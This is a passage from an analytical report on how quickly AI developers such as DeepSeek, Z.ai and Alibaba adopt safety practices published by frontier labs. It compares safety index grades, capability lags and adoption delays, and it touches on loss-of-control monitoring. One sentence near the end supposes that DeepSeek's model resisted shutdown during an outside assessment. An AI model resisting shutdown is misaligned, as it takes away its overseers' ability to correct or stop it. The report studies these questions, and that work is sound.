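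Concordia also runs a platform that monitors frontier models for misuse and loss-of-control risks. Its 2026 results reportedly showed that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety on loss of control had stagnated. Commercial incentives could explain this split, because outsiders notice failures to stop misuse more easily than poor control of agents. A simpler possible explanation is that nobody yet knows how to prevent loss of control reliably. In that case the originators would be stuck too, and the stagnation would not add to the safety deficit.

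### Companies with access to the same research

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index suggests that companies that can read the same papers still differ in safety, which would mean that access to research is not the main obstacle. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. Its reviewers graded the companies in the domains they knew best, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The table gives the overall scores and the grades in three domains.

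| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | No |
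| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

An American, a Chinese and a French company failed overall. All three had access to published safety research, and neither nationality nor language explains why they did so much worse than Anthropic.

xAI is the best evidence that motive matters. It can recruit from the same pool of engineers as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has published a safety framework. But the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. xAI appears to have had the means to do more and chosen not to. The institute also writes that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk, which suggests a lack of interest more than a lack of information.

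Lack of ability may still be part of the explanation. The institute found no relevant safety papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and a company that does little safety research will find it harder to use other people's research. Mistral's models are also less capable than the leaders' and so need fewer precautions, which means its score overstates how far behind it is on safety for a given level of capability.

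The grades partly measure openness, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice. The five companies that answered its survey also have the five highest scores. Answering earned some credit because it is one of the 37 indicators, and it let companies describe work they had not published. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer, and the grades don't show how much each explanation matters.

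The "current harms" domain comes closest to measuring results. It covers performance on safety benchmarks, how well safeguards resist tampering, and the record of serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- there, ahead of Meta and xAI, although Meta was well ahead of both Chinese companies overall. The two therefore look worse when judged by what they publish than by how their models perform.

Even this domain measures more than the safety of models. It includes military work, and the reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. A company with billions of users will also have more incidents than one with fewer users.

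The institute attributes the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to China's regulations, so published research may not explain Z.ai's and Alibaba's better grades. If the institute is right, much of these companies' safety belongs in S_0, the level they would have reached without anyone else's publications.

No company had run controlled experiments on whether its flagship model in the index helped people cause harm. That is a serious omission, but because every company shares it, it doesn't put followers further behind frontier developers on safety.

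The index can't show whether safety improved later in 2026. DeepSeek's and xAI's grades fell from D in the previous edition to F, but DeepSeek has since published its risk policy and commissioned Concordia's assessment, so its F for safety frameworks is already out of date.

### How far behind in capability

The optimist's fourth premise is that copiers adopt safety work in time. A rough test for a fast follower is whether its safety work lags behind the originator's by about as long as its capability does.

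Even the delay in capability is hard to measure. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It treated models like students sitting the same exam, in which each model i has an ability θᵢ and each question j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of solving a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then put ability on a scale where 200 more points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given problem.

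DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI's evaluation included non-public tests, and the model did worse on some of them. CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate, because developers tend to report the tests they do well on and may have prepared for the public ones.

Other estimates cover open-weight models as a group. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, and mentions export controls and a crackdown on distillation among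 the pressures on them. If the crackdown does slow some developers, that would suggest they had relied on distillation.

### How far behind in safety

Anthropic published its first scaling policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. DeepSeek posted its policy on 3 December 2026, as Yicai Global confirms. That gap of about 38 months is more than twelve times the three-month lag in overall capability and about six times the lag in cybersecurity.

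That comparison is unfair, partly because it compares the capability of the best open-weight model, which is Moonshot's, with DeepSeek's safety policy. For DeepSeek alone, CAISI's eight months is the better figure for capability.

The 38-month count also starts too early. DeepSeek was a new company in September 2023 and had no frontier model that needed such a policy. Counting from the release of R1 in January 2025 shortens the delay to about 22 months. Even the companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not have to publish frameworks until February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic's policy, so a wait of more than a year was normal for the industry.

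DeepSeek may also have begun the work earlier than its publication date suggests. It signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024, published an evaluation of its models in September 2025 and reportedly ran other tests in private. A company might follow most of a policy for a year before it releases a summary. And DeepSeek had to decide when to release the weights of its strongest models, a decision Anthropic doesn't face because it keeps Claude's weights private.

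Other companies have been slower than DeepSeek. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, almost 33 months after Anthropic published its policy, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had still not published a framework. An average delay would make the industry look faster than it is, because it would include only the companies that have published one. A written policy is also only a first step, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether DeepSeek's policy has ever changed a release.

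The safety deficit is defined by what each developer does at the same capability, so a better comparison is between V4 Pro and GPT-5, which were roughly level. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 on the day it launched. Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro came out seven months after DeepSeek released the first version of the model, and more than three months after the release of the version it tested. DeepSeek may have had private results much earlier, but the public, including anyone deciding whether to use the weights, got the outside assessment three to seven months late. That delay is much shorter than 38 months, though still long when the whole capability gap may be eight months.

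### Techniques that spread faster

Individual methods can spread faster than policies. OpenAI researchers published their design for sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, in June 2024. A team at Fudan University had adapted it to a Llama model by October. Alibaba took nearly two years to release its own sparse autoencoders for the Qwen models, although it may have used them internally before that.

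Safety classifiers took about as long. Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier with public weights, in December 2023. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard 21 months later, a month before OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. Alibaba may well have filtered its own services much earlier, since Chinese content rules gave it a reason to.

Restricting a dangerous model requires a developer to give up more, yet the delay here was much shorter, at only four months. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and by mid-August Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, which Inferential Gap ranks among the most significant frontier safety moves by a Chinese developer so far. Z.ai may have followed Anthropic's example, or it may have reacted to the same problem, since GLM-5.3 was also good at finding vulnerabilities.

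| Practice | First example | Later example | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|

| Restricted release of a model with strong hacking skills | Anthropic, April 2026 | Z.ai, August 2026 | 4 months |
| OpenAI's autoencoder design | OpenAI, June 2024 | Fudan University, October 2024 | 4 months |
| Safety classifier with public weights | Meta, December 2023 | Alibaba, September 2025 | 21 months |
| The same design at a Chinese developer | OpenAI, June 2024 | Alibaba, first half of 2026 | Nearly 2 years |
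| Policy linking capability to safeguards | Anthropic, September 2023 | DeepSeek, December 2026 | 38 months |

The table can't establish a general rule because it has so few examples, and they were chosen because their dates are known. It loosely fits the earlier account of what makes a copier adopt safety work. Alibaba took about two years to release a filter and interpretability tools, which are also useful for other purposes, while DeepSeek took more than three years to publish a rule that could stop it from releasing a product. Z.ai's staged release is an exception, but delaying one model is a smaller sacrifice than promising to delay every model that crosses a set threshold.

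### Separating out the effect of publication

These delays don't show how much difference publication made. If a follower adopts a practice four months after an originator describes it, the follower may have read the description, run into the same problem or responded to the same regulator. A long delay is just as ambiguous, because publication may have done nothing for DeepSeek, or DeepSeek might have taken five years without it.

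Other pressures grew as the research accumulated. Thorbecke notes that Chinese officials recently announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI, and that the government's September framework added loss of control to its list of risks. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek's policy appeared about a week after Concordia's assessment. DeepSeek could hardly have written the policy in a week, but it had commissioned the tests and may have expected bad results. If it changed course because its own model resisted shutdown, it was responding to evidence that no foreign paper could have given it.

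Researchers could make some progress by comparing safety methods that originators publish with methods they keep private. For the same follower over the same period,

effect of publication ≈ change where methods are public − change where methods are private

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer's score for resisting ordinary jailbreaks rises by 30 points and its score for refusing dangerous biology questions rises by 10. Pressure from regulators and customers might explain a 10-point gain in both scores, and the other 20 points of the jailbreak gain would then be attributed to published research. This estimate is valid only if the developer was equally motivated to improve in both areas and found both equally hard.

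CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 roughly fit this reasoning. The model resisted public jailbreaks fairly well, and much has been published about those. It did worse in biology, where originators keep their best tests and classifiers private. But Z.ai also had more reason to work on ordinary refusals, which customers and regulators notice, than on biology questions that few customers ask. CAISI also tested the model only once, so its results can't show whether safety has changed over time.

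The evidence would be clearer if an originator released something it had long kept private, such as a working classifier for biological weapons. Researchers could then check whether followers' safeguards soon improved in biology but not elsewhere.
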